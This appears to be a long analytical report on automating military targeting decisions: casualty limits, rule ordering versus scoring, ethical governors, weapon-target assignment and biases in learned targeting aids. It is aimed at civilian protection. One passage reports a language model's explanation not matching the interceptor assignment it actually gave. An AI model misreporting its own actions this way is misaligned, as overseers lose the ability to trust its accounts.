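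The rule also changes who must approve an attack at a single number, which matters because the estimates are so imprecise. In the earlier example of two buildings, a small map error raised the night estimate from 9 to 18. With a limit of 10, that error would determine whether the command could approve the attack itself or had to ask Washington.

A fixed casualty limit gives staff a reason to keep their estimates from exceeding it. If the limit is 10 and the estimate is 12, they might redesign the attack to bring the estimate down to 10, which protects civilians if the new plan really is safer. They might also lower the estimate by choosing a lower population density from the range they consider plausible, without making the attack any safer. Either practice would leave an unusual number of files with estimates of 10 and few with estimates of 11, so an auditor would have to read the files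 to tell which practice caused the pattern.

Finally, the rule applies to each strike separately and ignores the casualties expected from earlier ones. Suppose the limit is 10 and the estimates are accurate on average. Twenty strikes estimated at 9 casualties each would be expected to cause 180 in total, but none would go to higher authority, while a single strike estimated at 11 would.

McDonell did a similar calculation with real figures. The coalition acknowledged 4,589 air strikes in Iraq and Syria in 2016. If a limit of 10 casualties per strike had applied throughout, it would have allowed 45,890 casualties. He stressed that the actual toll was far lower. Airwars had counted at least 2,831 civilian deaths, and the United States had confirmed 220. His total is a theoretical maximum, since the higher limit applied only in certain areas and most strikes were not expected to hurt civilians.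 But the limit itself would not have prevented a total close to that maximum.

Treating strikes separately also gives staff an incentive to divide them. If a compound contains two military buildings and an attack on each endangers 9 different civilians, the estimate for the compound is 18 and the attack needs referral. If staff list the buildings as separate targets, each has an estimate of 9 and neither attack needs referral.

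When finding targets was slow, limited staff capacity kept the total down, but that restraint weakens as software speeds up the work. McAvoy, Rogers and Gillard (2026), in *Speed, Scale and Disregard*, a report for the Norwegian Refugee Council, warn that AI systems can generate potential targets faster than people can validate them. With a limit of 10 per attack, a headquarters that attacks five targets a day can accept up to 50 estimated casualties daily without asking anyone. At a hundred targets a day, it can accept up to 1,000.

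### A cumulative budget and a sliding limit

A cumulative budget would make approval depend on the casualties expected from earlier strikes. Suppose a command may approve strikes until their estimates add up to 100 in a month, after which further strikes with expected casualties need higher approval. The first eleven strikes at 9 each use 99. The twelfth would bring the total to 108, so it and the remaining eight need higher approval. Listing a compound as two targets would no longer help avoid this, because both estimates count towards the same total.

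A budget has other problems. Staff could use it up on minor targets early in the month and have none left for an important one later. They could also carry out eleven strikes on the last day of one month and eleven on the first day of the next, with 198 expected casualties in two days. The most troubling objection is that officers may come to see any unused budget as an entitlement, although the treaty gives nobody an allowance of civilian casualties.

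Counting actual casualties against the budget, instead of estimates, would remove the reward for estimating low, but it would reward commands for not investigating. Aerial video misses many casualties, as the Afghan cases from 2010 showed, so a command that never investigated on the ground would use up its budget very slowly.

The other repair is to let the limit vary with the target's value, as American limits partly did. Suppose the limit is one casualty per point of advantage. An attack estimated to cause 9 casualties against a 5-point target now needs referral, while one estimated to cause 11 against a 12-point target does not. This brings the limit closer to the proportionality rule.

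The resemblance is also a danger, because a sliding limit looks like the exchange rate that the treaty doesn't provide, and people may mistake it for a test of lawfulness even more readily than a fixed one. It also gives staff a reason to exaggerate a target's importance, which is harder to audit than a count of residents. And unless the target's value is discounted for uncertainty, attacks on leaders get the largest allowance even when the evidence is poor. If a leader worth 30 points has a 10% chance of being in the building, the expected value is 3 points, so the limit on this scale should be 3, not 30.

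The table compares the three rules, using a fixed limit of 10, a fresh budget of 100 and a sliding limit of one casualty per point.

| Proposed strikes | Fixed limit | Cumulative budget | Sliding limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty at 9 casualties, 5 points each | None referred | Last nine referred | All referred |
| Twenty at 9 casualties, 12 points each | None referred | Last nine referred | None referred |
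| One at 11 casualties, 12 points | Referred | Not referred | Not referred |
| One at 90 casualties, 100 points | Referred | Not referred | Not referred |

The last row shows why neither alternative should fully replace the fixed limit. A command could apply all three and refer any strike that fails one. It would then refer more strikes, including some that plainly deserve approval, and the target may leave during each referral.

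### Why the number suits software

A casualty limit is the easiest part of this doctrine to program. The check needs two whole numbers that the staff already have, and it returns yes or no. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had authorised two automated estimation tools by 2009, so software already did much of the arithmetic. For a limit of 10, a tester can enter 9, 10 and 11 and see whether the program follows the rule. No comparable test exists for "excessive", because there is no agreed list of right answers.

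Even this simple rule can be coded wrongly. In Garlasco's account of 2003, an estimate equal to the threshold went to higher authority, but under the 2009 instruction an estimate equal to the limit did not. In code, the two versions differ by one symbol. A program that rounds 10.4 to the nearest whole number instead of rounding up would approve an attack that the instruction sends to higher authority. If the program treats a missing estimate as zero, an attack that nobody has assessed will appear to be the safest on the list.

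These errors are easy to find and fix, but preserving what the number meant to the people using it is harder. A screen that marks every estimate up to 10 as "low" correctly applies the 2009 rule, but a hurried commander may read "low" as "lawful". Dorsey argues that AI decision-support systems carry over and amplify the logic of the limit, because they automate the estimates and present them as reasons for or against an attack.

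A program could just as easily keep a running total and warn a commander that the last twenty approvals carried 180 expected casualties. It could also let someone raise the limit from 0 to 10 for every later attack by editing one setting. Staff would then stop referring the kinds of attack they had referred the day before, although the evidence, targets and law were the same.

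## How do the rules combine, and how does that differ from maximising a score?

The casualty limit is the last of several rules that a proposed attack must pass. Each rule applies only to the options that the earlier rules have left.

An option *d* is one way of attacking one target. For each option, *q*(*d*) is the probability that the target is military, *A*(*d*) is the anticipated military advantage and *c*(*d*) is the expected number of civilian casualties. The required certainty is *q\** and the casualty limit is *L*.

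| Step | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude | Remove protected places and anything that staff cannot identify as military | Keep *d* only if it is off the no-strike list and *q*(*d*) ≥ *q\** |
| Compare | Among options with similar advantage, keep the least harmful | Drop *d* if a remaining option *e* has *A*(*e*) ≈ *A*(*d*) and *c*(*e*) < *c*(*d*) |
| Judge | Reject attacks whose expected harm would be excessive | Drop *d* if *c*(*d*) is excessive in relation to *A*(*d*) |
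| Refer | Send attacks above the casualty limit to a higher authority | If *c*(*d*) > *L*, the command may not approve *d* itself |

The commander may choose any surviving option or none. Somebody still has to set *q\** and decide what is excessive.

This order is close to staff practice. In *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, Kwik, Zurek and van Engers place distinction and the comparison of similar targets in the phase when staff analyse targets. Proportionality comes later, when staff consider how to attack. Staff repeat the tests until the attack begins, in case the facts have changed.

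The order in which the rules are applied can change the result. Suppose an unidentified building offers about the same advantage as a lawful target and endangers fewer civilians. If staff compared the two before filtering out unidentified objects, they would reject the lawful target in favour of the building. They would then filter out the building too, leaving no target.

The word "similar" causes another difficulty. Suppose advantages within half a point of each other are similar, and four lawful options have advantages of 10, 9.5, 9 and 8.5, with 4, 3, 2 and 1 expected casualties. If staff compare every pair of similar options and reject the one with more expected casualties, only the option worth 8.5 remains, although 8.5 is not similar to 10. If they compare the most valuable option only with those similar to it, they choose the one worth 9.5. Article 57 does not specify which reading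 is right, but a programmer has to pick one.

### Four options

In this invented example, the required certainty is 90%, the casualty limit is 10, and advantages within one point of each other count as similar. X, Y and Z meet the required certainty. W is a site with a 30% chance of being military and would be worth 40 points if it were, so its expected advantage is 12. The last three columns give the weighted sum introduced earlier, *A* − *w* × *c*, as a score.

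| Option | Advantage | Casualties | Result of the procedure | Score, *w* = 0.1 | Score, *w* = 0.5 | Score, *w* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 6 | Dropped in favour of Y | 9.4 | 7 | 4 |
| Y | 9.5 | 1 | Command may approve | 9.4 | 9 | 8.5 |
| Z | 20 | 25 | Higher review | 17.5 | 7.5 | −5 |
| W | 12 | 5 | Excluded | 11.5 | 9.5 | 7 |

Z goes to higher review only if the commander does not find 25 casualties excessive for 20 points. Otherwise the commander rejects it.

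The score puts Z first when *w* is below 0.4, W first between 0.4 and 0.625, and Y first above that. Setting *w* at 1 to match doctrine would therefore put Y first, but W would still come second, and it would come first if Y's target moved away. W also beats X at every positive weight, because it has more advantage and fewer casualties.

### Why no weight restores the filter

If W endangered half a civilian on average instead of five, it would outscore Y at every positive weight, and raising *w* would widen its lead. Changing *w* only changes how much each casualty counts in the score, whereas the filter depends on who or what the target is.

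The score does reflect the doubt about W, since the 30% chance reduced its advantage from 40 to 12. But a high enough value can offset any doubt. A site with a 3% chance of being military and a value of 400 also has an expected advantage of 12.

One possible fix is to count the people at the site itself, whom the casualty estimate leaves out. If 20 people are there, all of them civilians unless the site is military, the 70% chance of error adds 14 expected casualties. W's score at *w* = 0.5 then falls from 9.5 to 2.5, the lowest of the four. This improves the score but doesn't make it a filter, because W would score 20.5 and lead again if the site were worth 100 points instead of 40.

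Another repair is to subtract a large penalty from the score of any site below the required certainty. If advantage cannot exceed 100 points, a penalty of 101 keeps every such site below zero, the score for not attacking. This works because the penalty has the same effect as the filter. It requires *q* and *q\**, which the original score did not use, and it would fail if someone later rescaled advantage to run up to 1,000 without raising the penalty.

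A single weight also handles the comparison step badly. Y beats X whenever *w* is above 0.1. But if two options had advantages of 10 and 9.5 and expected casualties of 1.1 and 1, the procedure would still select the less harmful one, while the score would rank it higher only if *w* were above 5. At a weight of 5, X scores −20, so a weight high enough to reflect small differences in harm would rule out many attacks that the procedure leaves to the commander's judgement.

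The filter also has a drawback, because it excludes a site that is 89% certain, however valuable, and keeps a trivial one that is 91% certain. A score avoids that jump, but only by letting military advantage make up for doubt.

### Arkin's ethical governor

In 2009 Ronald Arkin and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology described a program that applied such rules to a simulated armed drone. They called it an ethical governor, after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. The survey *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) reports that researchers generally credit the governor as the first implementation of ethical machine reasoning.

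The governor sits between the software that proposes an action and the machinery that carries it out. It first checks whether the identification is certain enough to meet a threshold. It then checks the attack against a list of prohibitions, such as one on attacking near a cultural landmark, and any match blocks the attack. If nothing matches, the attack still needs a positive instruction in the rules of engagement. Finally, the governor searches for the least harmful option and looks up whether that much harm is acceptable.

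The lookup uses a grid that sets how much collateral damage is permitted at each of five levels of military necessity. The limit is none at level 1, low at level 2, medium at levels 3 and 4, and high at level 5. Since "high" is the top category and is open-ended, a target at level 5 cannot fail this test, however many civilians are nearby. Arkin's team described the values as hypothetical, but any grid that permits damage in an open-ended top category has the same gap.

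In one simulation the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because it treated the cemetery as a cultural landmark. In another, a convoy was near a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. The governor permitted an attack that spared both buildings but endangered the people in the taxi.

The program would exclude W for the same reason that doctrine does. But people have to give it the threshold, the locations of protected places, the necessity of each target and the contents of the grid, and it also has to perceive the situation correctly. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) asks how anyone can ensure that a war robot classifies situations correctly, and Arkin's team had assumed that accurate discrimination would become possible. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) adds that no known governor could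 determine whether a response is proportional. The grid supports this, because the program only looked up a judgement that a person had already made. This objection is serious for a robot acting alone, but weaker for a decision-support system whose user makes the judgement.

Later designs also keep rules separate from goals. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) lists governors that combine learned risk estimates with explicit reasoning about obligations, and an architecture called GRACE that separates reasoning about norms from the pursuit of goals. It proposes tracking a machine's accumulated deviation from acceptable behaviour, whereas earlier governors judged single actions or short plans. For targeting, this would resemble the cumulative casualty budget more than the limit on each strike. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which proposes an architecture for keeping autonomous systems under law,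 also describes distinction, proportionality and precautions as requirements that each attack must meet rather than as penalties to weigh against the gain.

### Writing the treaty as formulas

*Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law* (Zurek, Kwik and van Engers, 2023) comes closest to programming the whole procedure. A distinction filter removes unlawful targets. Separate tests then cover the comparison of similar targets, proportionality, the duty to minimise harm, the commander's goals and weapons treaties. The system ranks the options that pass every test by military advantage. If none pass, no lawful attack meets the goals. The system has no step for referring the decision to a higher authority.

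Learned models may supply the inputs, but the designers want the legal tests in explicit formulas so that people can see why an attack passed. This also makes the formulas easy to criticise. In the earlier paper, Kwik and colleagues call an attack proportionate if harm divided by advantage is no more than a coefficient *p*. Someone has to choose *p*, which sets how much harm is acceptable per unit of advantage. If *p* is 1, X and Y pass and Z fails with a ratio of 1.25, but Z passes if *p* is raised to 1.5.

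The 2023 formulas change some of the rules. Article 57 compares targets of "similar" advantage, but the formula compares only targets whose expected advantages are equal, so it never compares X with Y. The test for minimising harm still removes both X and Z, because it keeps only the option with the most advantage per unit of harm. Only one option therefore reaches the final ranking, unless there is a tie.

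The tests can also run in parallel, but this brings back the problem of order. Suppose a fifth option has an advantage of 0.5 and 0.01 expected casualties. That is 50 points of advantage per expected casualty, against 9.5 for Y, so only the fifth option passes the test for minimising harm. If it is too trivial to serve the commander's goals, no option passes every test, even though Y was lawful and useful.

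The proportionality formula in the 2023 paper appears to contain an error. An attack passes if its advantage is no greater than *p* times a measure of civilian well-being, so a higher advantage can make an attack fail. A program would apply the formula as written, including the mistake that a human reader would notice and correct.

These faults can be fixed. Zurek and colleagues say the main difficulty is putting values on advantage and harm. They observe that any commander would prefer 5 civilian deaths to 10, but that it is less clear how much worse it is to destroy a museum and its art than a hotel with civilians inside. They suggest getting the values from formulas or from a model trained on examples that people have rated. The Asser Institute's *New Working Paper on Computational Modelling of the Proportionality Analysis under IHL* (2022) announced a related working paper, which offers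 a weighting model of proportionality for decision-support systems. In each case, even if the legal test is correct, the answer depends on ratings that somebody else supplied.

### Weapon-target assignment

Operations research, the mathematical study of how to use limited resources, has a much older tradition of automated targeting. In its weapon-target assignment problem, the task is to distribute weapons across a list of targets, and the usual approach is to optimise a score.

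*Distributed Marginal Return* (Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent version for groups of machines with poor communications. Its algorithm is designed to minimise the value of the targets expected to survive plus the cost of the weapons used. The targets and their values are inputs, so distinction has to happen before the algorithm runs. The total has no term for civilians, so the algorithm scores two assignments with the same total equally, even if one endangers nobody and the other endangers fifty people.

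Mammadov and colleagues nevertheless write in their introduction that advanced assignment algorithms minimise collateral damage by making operations more precise. Precision may have that effect, but this objective omits collateral damage. The omission matters less for missile defence, which they emphasise, than it would for targets in a town.

Other work does include harm to civilians. *Effect-based weapon-target assignment with minimised collateral damage* (Bogdanowicz, Tolano and Patel, 2016) presents an algorithm that achieves a desired effect on each target while minimising collateral damage and excess force. The military effect is a constraint, and civilian harm is a quantity to reduce. This resembles the duty to take precautions, but it includes no test of proportionality. If the least harmful way of achieving the effect would cause 500 civilian casualties, an algorithm of this form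 would still recommend it. With a limit on casualties added, it could report that no acceptable assignment exists.

An analyst can also avoid choosing a weight. *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026) treats damage to targets and the cost of weapons as separate criteria, and looks for the Pareto frontier, the set of options that no other option beats on one criterion without being worse on the other. Applied to advantage and casualties, this method would keep Y, Z and W and drop X, because W beats X on both. If the filter removes W, X returns to the frontier, and only the comparison under Article 57 then eliminates it. A frontier leaves the trade-off to a person, but someone still has to remove the unlawful options first.

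A language model can weigh factors without showing the weights. Autenrieb and Ostermann (2025), in *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making*, simulated an air defence with ten interceptors, ten incoming threats and three sites to protect. A conventional program would use four explicit weights, for distance, speed, threat level and context. They instead gave OpenAI's GPT-4o mini the figures and written preferences, such as protecting high-priority sites and avoiding frequent changes. The defence stopped every threat, and conventional algorithms did about as well.

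Autenrieb and Ostermann see the lack of fixed weights as an advantage, because weights that suit one scenario can fail in another. They also consider the results more interpretable. But the model still trades one consideration against another, and the instructions don't show at what rate. The model's short explanation is a poor substitute for stated weights, because it may not match the assignment. In the paper's illustrative response, the explanation mentions reassigning two interceptors, but the assignment is identical to the previous one in the sample prompt. The software checks the answer's format and whether each interceptor has a valid target, but not whether the explanation matches. The simulation had no civilian term, so it does not test how a language model would treat civilian harm.

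### Is the ordered procedure a fiction?

A sceptic could object that commanders trade everything off in practice and use the ordered procedure only to describe their decisions afterwards. Some evidence supports this. Just Security's *Avoiding Collateral Damage on the Battlefield*, by writers who have served in military operations, calls the law a "delicate balancing" of humanitarian concerns and military needs, and accepts that the balance reflects people's perspectives. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote in their 2009 instruction that other factors, including operational objectives and risk to friendly forces, may outweigh the collateral damage estimate. The president or the defence secretary may also modify the categories of protected objects as the military or political situation requires.

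Even the duty to minimise harm involves a trade-off, since a precaution that would sacrifice too much military advantage does not count as feasible. Military Times reports that in a planned strike, commanders can wait for the moment and method least likely to hurt civilians. In an urgent strike, they may have only one option, so they cannot carry out the comparison step.

But most of this weighing takes place inside the steps, or when somebody sets the thresholds. The objection holds only if a large enough gain could get an excluded target approved with nothing else changing. The Joint Chiefs' instruction is evidence against this, because it keeps the no-strike list separate from a list of valid military targets that are restricted for reasons such as politics, the environment or the loss of intelligence. If a large enough gain could justify striking any target, there would be little reason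 to keep the lists apart. A hospital moves to a target list because of evidence that the enemy is using it, not because destroying it has become more valuable.

The sceptic has a stronger case about uncertain identification. Schmitt and Schauss would let the required certainty fall as the target's value rises, which turns part of the filter into a trade-off. Haque's minimum level of certainty keeps a filter, though at a lower level, and would still exclude W.

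Commanders may also break the rules, but the rules still apply when they do. If a command attacks W, an investigator can identify the step at which the attack should have stopped. Under the score with *w* = 0.5, attacking W is the correct result, so the investigator would find no breach.

Past decisions may not reveal which rule a commander followed. Suppose the commander has refused every unidentified site, and none had an expected advantage above 20 points. Either a filter that excludes unidentified sites or a scoring rule that subtracts 25 points for poor identification would produce those refusals. The two would differ on an unidentified site with an expected advantage of 30 points and no expected casualties. The filter excludes it, but the scoring rule gives it 5 points and recommends the attack.

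## How can training change the rule a model is meant to follow?

Developers of a learned targeting aid choose the records it learns from, the signals it receives, the kind of error that training should reduce, and the score at which it flags someone. Any of these choices can change the rule the model applies, even if everyone means to follow the manual. Training sometimes copies a fault that the manual or the analysts already had, and sometimes damages a sound rule.

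### Records that leave out deaths

Suppose attacks of a certain kind kill nine civilians on average, but the records include only a third of the deaths. A model that perfectly fits those records will predict three deaths. If the command's casualty limit is five, it can approve such an attack itself, although an accurate estimate would send the decision to a higher authority. Testing the model on more records from the same archive won't reveal the error, because they also omit two-thirds of the deaths.

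If the records always missed two-thirds of the deaths, developers could correct the count by multiplying it by three. But suppose investigators record three-quarters of deaths outdoors and only a quarter of deaths indoors, which are harder to detect from the air. They would record 3 deaths from an attack that kills 4 people outdoors, and 2 from an attack that kills 8 people indoors. A model fitted to these figures would rank the deadlier attack as the safer one.

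The gap between official counts and local reports can be large, as it was in the campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. Airwars' *US-led Coalition in Iraq & Syria* compares the two.

| Count | Incidents | Civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed by the US-led coalition | 342 | 1,437 |
| Confirmed, or graded "fair" by Airwars | 1,538 | 8,220 to 13,294 |
| All local allegations against the coalition | 2,984 | 19,182 to 29,761 |

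A "fair" report has at least two credible sources and a likely or confirmed military action nearby. Counting these reports makes the toll six to nine times the coalition's official one. Most of the difference comes from incidents missing from the coalition's count. Airwars includes 4.5 times as many incidents, and its average toll per incident is at most about twice the coalition's. A strike whose victims the coalition has not confirmed could easily enter the training data as one that hurt nobody.

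A former coalition commander complained in 2017 that the campaign's critics often relied on scant information from questionable sources. For *The Uncounted* (2017), New York Times reporters visited the sites of 103 air strikes in three areas of northern Iraq, and air force analysts compared the locations with the coalition's log. Of the 30 strikes that the analysts classed as probably the coalition's, six had killed civilians. With a looser match, 15 of 65 had. The coalition's own figures implied that one strike in 157 had killed civilians.

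All three areas were towns or city neighbourhoods, so one in five is probably too high for the campaign as a whole. But a model fitted to the coalition's figures would predict civilian deaths from 0.6% of strikes, even in these areas, where the reporters found them after 20%. The log also had errors. The nearest strike it recorded to a water plant in the town of Qaiyara was 600 metres away, although the coalition had published a video of a direct hit. Developers who matched reported deaths to logged strikes by location would discard any deaths reported at such a site.

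The coalition also undercounted deaths in incidents it acknowledged. Azmat Khan's 2021 investigation for the same newspaper, reprinted in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist*, analysed 1,311 of the military's confidential assessments of reported civilian casualties. The military had accepted 216 of the reports as credible. Across all 1,311 cases, its investigators visited only one site and interviewed witnesses or survivors only twice. About 37% of the accepted reports came from earlier ground investigations by journalists or aid and rights groups, and for those the official tolls roughly matched outside reporting. For the rest, Khan found nearly twice as many deaths as the military had acknowledged.

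The recorded causes look unreliable too. Misidentification appears in 4% of the military's cases, but Khan found it was a major factor at 17% of the sites she visited, where it accounted for nearly a third of the deaths and injuries. Her sites were not a random sample, which may explain part of the difference. Still, a model trained on the official causes to warn of risky strikes would probably give misidentification too little weight.

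### Outcomes nobody can observe

Even perfect investigators could count casualties only from attacks that went ahead. Statisticians call this problem selective labels, and *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates it with bail. Courts use software to predict whether a defendant would fail to appear for trial, but if a judge keeps the defendant in jail, nobody learns whether the prediction was right.

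Suppose a command considers 100 attacks beside busy markets. In 40 cases an officer watching live video sees that the street is empty, and the commander approves. In the other 60 the street is crowded, and the commander refuses. Nobody records whether the street was empty. The approved attacks cause 1 casualty each on average, and the refused ones would have caused 10. A model fitted to the results will predict 1 casualty for any attack beside a market, and the more carefully the officer screens the attacks, the lower that prediction will be. The average over all 100 proposals is 6.4 casualties, but with a limit of 5 the model would let every one through without referral.

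More data of the same kind would not help. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives a range of possible answers for cases where decision-makers saw information that the records lack. It gets a single answer only by assuming that selection depended only on recorded facts and that every kind of case had some chance of selection. In the market example, if no attack could hurt more than 50 people, the records are consistent with any average from 0.4 to 30.4.

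*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) offers a partial remedy for missing outcomes. If chance largely determines which judge hears a case, some of the defendants whom a strict judge detains will resemble defendants whom a lenient judge released, and the outcomes of those released help estimate what the detained defendants would have done. To use this method, an army would have to record who decided each proposal and distribute similar proposals among commanders more or less at random. In practice, riskier attacks go to more senior officers. The method also fails when every commander refuses a proposal, as they should with a school on the no-strike list, and an army can't carry out refused attacks to complete its data.

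A training set could keep records of attacks that operators called off. Khan describes a 2017 strike in Mosul in which operators stopped twice because civilians had entered the area, before a third attempt killed a man pushing a cart. The two aborted attempts caused no casualties, but they are evidence of how often people used that road.

### Signals that stand in for the facts

Nobody can observe membership of an armed group directly, so developers use proxies. *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, gives the example of prepaid phone cards. Suppose 60% of fighters in a capital city use them and 10% of civilians do. A fighter is then six times as likely as a civilian to use one, so a prepaid card raises a 25% probability that someone is a fighter to 67%. In a district where 60% of civilians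 also use prepaid cards, the card is no evidence, and the correct probability is still 25%. A model fitted in the capital would give 67% in both places. *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* (2025), by the SIPRI researchers Bruun and Bo, names migrant workers as a group who might rely on such cards.

Proxies can also make a system miss people. SIPRI warns that a system might use phone activity to detect civilians and so miss those with little phone access. If one resident in five normally has an active phone, software can estimate the number of people present by multiplying the number of active phones by five. If the power then fails and only 4 phones are on in a shelter holding 100 people, the software will estimate that 20 people are there.

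These are hypothetical cases from a workshop of 15 experts, so they show how the error could arise but not how often it does. The evidence that proxies fail in war comes from mistakes by human analysts. According to Khan, analysts took men riding motorcycles "in formation" as the signature of an imminent attack, but they were just men on motorcycles. In some files, analysts assumed a building was empty because nobody ran out when aircraft approached, when families were gathering indoors for safety. In the Syrian hamlet of Tokhar, about 200 villagers were sheltering in four houses in July 2016 when US forces bombed what they believed were staging areas for fighters. The military concluded that 7 to 24 civilians might have died, but Khan documented more than 120 deaths. A model trained on the military's version would learn to classify a crowd arriving at night as fighters.

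More representative data would reduce these errors, but Bruun and Bo point out that armies would need to put local people under more surveillance to collect it.

### An error measure that treats both mistakes alike

Training reduces a quantity called the loss, which measures how wrong the model's answers are. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) explains that the simplest loss gives equal weight to false positives and false negatives. Suppose 100 people look identical in the data and 60 of them are fighters. Labelling them all as fighters produces 40 mistakes, while labelling them all as civilians produces 60, so a model that minimises mistakes will label them all as fighters.

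Suppose a model cannot distinguish among 100 people, of whom 60 are fighters and 40 are civilians. If training penalises both kinds of error equally, *a* equals *b* in the earlier threshold formula, and the model labels them all fighters. Yet a 40% chance of error is surely enough doubt to trigger the presumption of civilian status, which the Lieber Institute's *The Presumption of Civilian Status in Cases of Doubt* (2025) describes as straightforward and protective. If the penalty for mislabelling a civilian is nine times as large, labelling everyone a fighter gives a total penalty of 360 and labelling everyone a civilian gives 60, so the model labels them civilians.

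Many models produce a probability instead of a label, and a symmetric loss matters little if the probabilities are accurate and somebody chooses a suitable cut-off. But balancing the training data, a common practice, can make the probabilities inaccurate. When fighters are 2% of the population, a model can be 98% accurate by flagging nobody, so developers may balance the examples until half are fighters. Unless they correct for the balancing afterwards, the model gives someone with a 10% chance of being a fighter a score of 84%.

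*Neyman-Pearson Multi-class Classification via Cost-sensitive Learning* (2021) describes two ways to handle unequal errors. Cost-sensitive learning weights the worse mistake more heavily, as in the nine-to-one example. The Neyman-Pearson approach limits the rate of one kind of error and minimizes the other. A developer could, for example, allow the model to flag at most 0.05% of civilians, the rate of the stricter setting described earlier.

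The ceiling applies to the population, not to each person, so it is less like a legal rule than it sounds. The stricter setting correctly flagged 10,000 fighters and wrongly flagged 490 civilians, so civilians made up under 5% of the list. If it had found only 245 fighters, the same 490 civilians would have made up two-thirds of the list. The presumption of civilian status protects each individual, so a developer would also need to set a minimum probability for each person flagged. These points follow from the mathematics and don't show that any army has trained a targeting aid with a symmetric loss.

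### Cut-offs that follow demand

A cut-off takes seconds to change, and the person changing it may be thinking about how many names the headquarters needs. In this invented example, a model gives accurate probabilities for 200 people: 95% for 50, 85% for another 50, and 65% for the other 100.

| Names wanted | Lowest certainty accepted | Civilians expected on the list |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95% | 2.5 |
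| 100 | 85% | 10 |
| 200 | 65% | 45 |

The second 100 names on the list include 35 of the 45 civilians. If a headquarters asks for 200 names a day, it sets the required certainty at 65%, regardless of the threshold in the manual.

User demand can change a cut-off, as happened with face matching by British police. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey) reports that police chiefs learned in September 2024 that a face-matching system made more false matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The chiefs' council raised the confidence threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the change the following month. In its documents, the council acknowledged the reduction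 in bias but cited the harm to "operational effectiveness".

The police knew about the errors and had a working fix, but they dropped it within weeks because it produced too few matches. An army might guard its threshold more carefully, because a false target is far more dangerous than a false lead in a police search, and police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025.

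Changing the threshold doesn't necessarily break the law. Schmitt and Schauss would let it vary with the value of the target and the harm a mistake would do, but a shortage of names affects neither of these.

A score may also look like a probability without being one. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional walk-through made with the AI Now Institute, describes a system that rates residents from 1 to 10 and classes anyone at 7 or above as a member of the enemy army. The analyst has three minutes to confirm or reject a man who scores exactly 7, but can't tell from the score whether 70% of such people are fighters, or 20%. Someone would have to check how many people in a sample with that score are fighters before comparing the score with any legal standard.

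### Old data without a date

Suppose a report gives a 95% probability that a building is an enemy headquarters, and each month there is a 10% chance that the occupants leave. After six months, the probability that the headquarters is still there is about 50%. A model that receives "headquarters: 95%" without a date will still output 95%.

Strikes based on stale intelligence killed civilians well before learned targeting aids could be to blame. In March 2017 US forces struck two supposed headquarters in Tabqa, Syria, in a group of attacks that killed at least 10 civilians. Khan reports that the military's review found the intelligence for each headquarters came from a single report several months old. An informant told The New York Times that he had reported a mortar under some trees near Qaiyara. By the time the coalition acted, the mortar was gone, and the strike hit a family that had lived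 nearby.

The Tabqa file included a warning that evidence about one building's use was "insufficient". The officers went ahead anyway, so a written warning does not guarantee caution. But a model that reduces the file to one score can remove the warning. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) notes that unreliable inferences may be invisible to the user and in later reports. It also warns that data from one conflict may be unsuitable for testing a system meant for another.

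Whole populations change as well. SIPRI cites a rise in the share of people with disabilities from about 16% in peacetime to as much as 30% during conflict. A model fitted to peacetime movements could predict that residents will leave after a warning when many of them can't. Storing a date with every input and lowering old scores would help, provided someone has measured how quickly such information goes out of date.

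### Could learning improve on the manual?

Analysts made most of the mistakes described above without a learned model, so an imperfect model could still do better. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, from the American research organisation CNA, proposes software that would compare the images behind a casualty estimate with more recent ones and highlight changes, such as extra vehicles near a building. Other tools would detect passers-by, recognise protective symbols, or flag when operators tracking a suspect's car had begun to follow a different one.

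Such tools address real gaps in the manual. Khan found that more than half of the cases the military accepted involved someone who entered the target area after the weapon's release, and the casualty formula excludes passers-by. In June 2015 planners expected no civilian deaths from an attack on a car-bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq. As many as 70 people died, many of them from displaced families who had recently moved into empty houses nearby. A table of normal population densities would not count these families, but recent images might have revealed them.

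To train a better population model, developers would need counts of the people inside buildings at known times, including during fighting. These counts are scarce because people shelter out of view of cameras. Passers-by are easier to count, since long recordings of ordinary streets would show how many people use them at each hour. The recordings would have to include streets that nobody planned to attack, or the data would have the same selection problem.

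Consistency is another advantage of software. The officers in the proportionality experiment disagreed widely about the same case, whereas fixed software can return the same estimate every time it is given the same inputs. But when analysts make independent mistakes, some of the errors cancel out, while a fault in shared software affects every file in the same direction. Developers can correct such a fault in casualty estimates if they have reliable counts, but they have no agreed answers to use in correcting judgements of what is "excessive".

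The strongest argument for learning is that developers can recalibrate a model against results, which apparently never happened with the American method. If ground teams find an average of 9 casualties where the estimate was 3, developers can correct the estimate for that kind of attack. The teams would have to visit a random sample of strikes, including those that led to no complaint. A sample of 200 would be enough for a first check. If one strike in five kills civilians, the teams should find about 40 such strikes, and their estimate of the rate would be accurate to within roughly six percentage points. If the official rate of one in 157 is right, they should find one or two.

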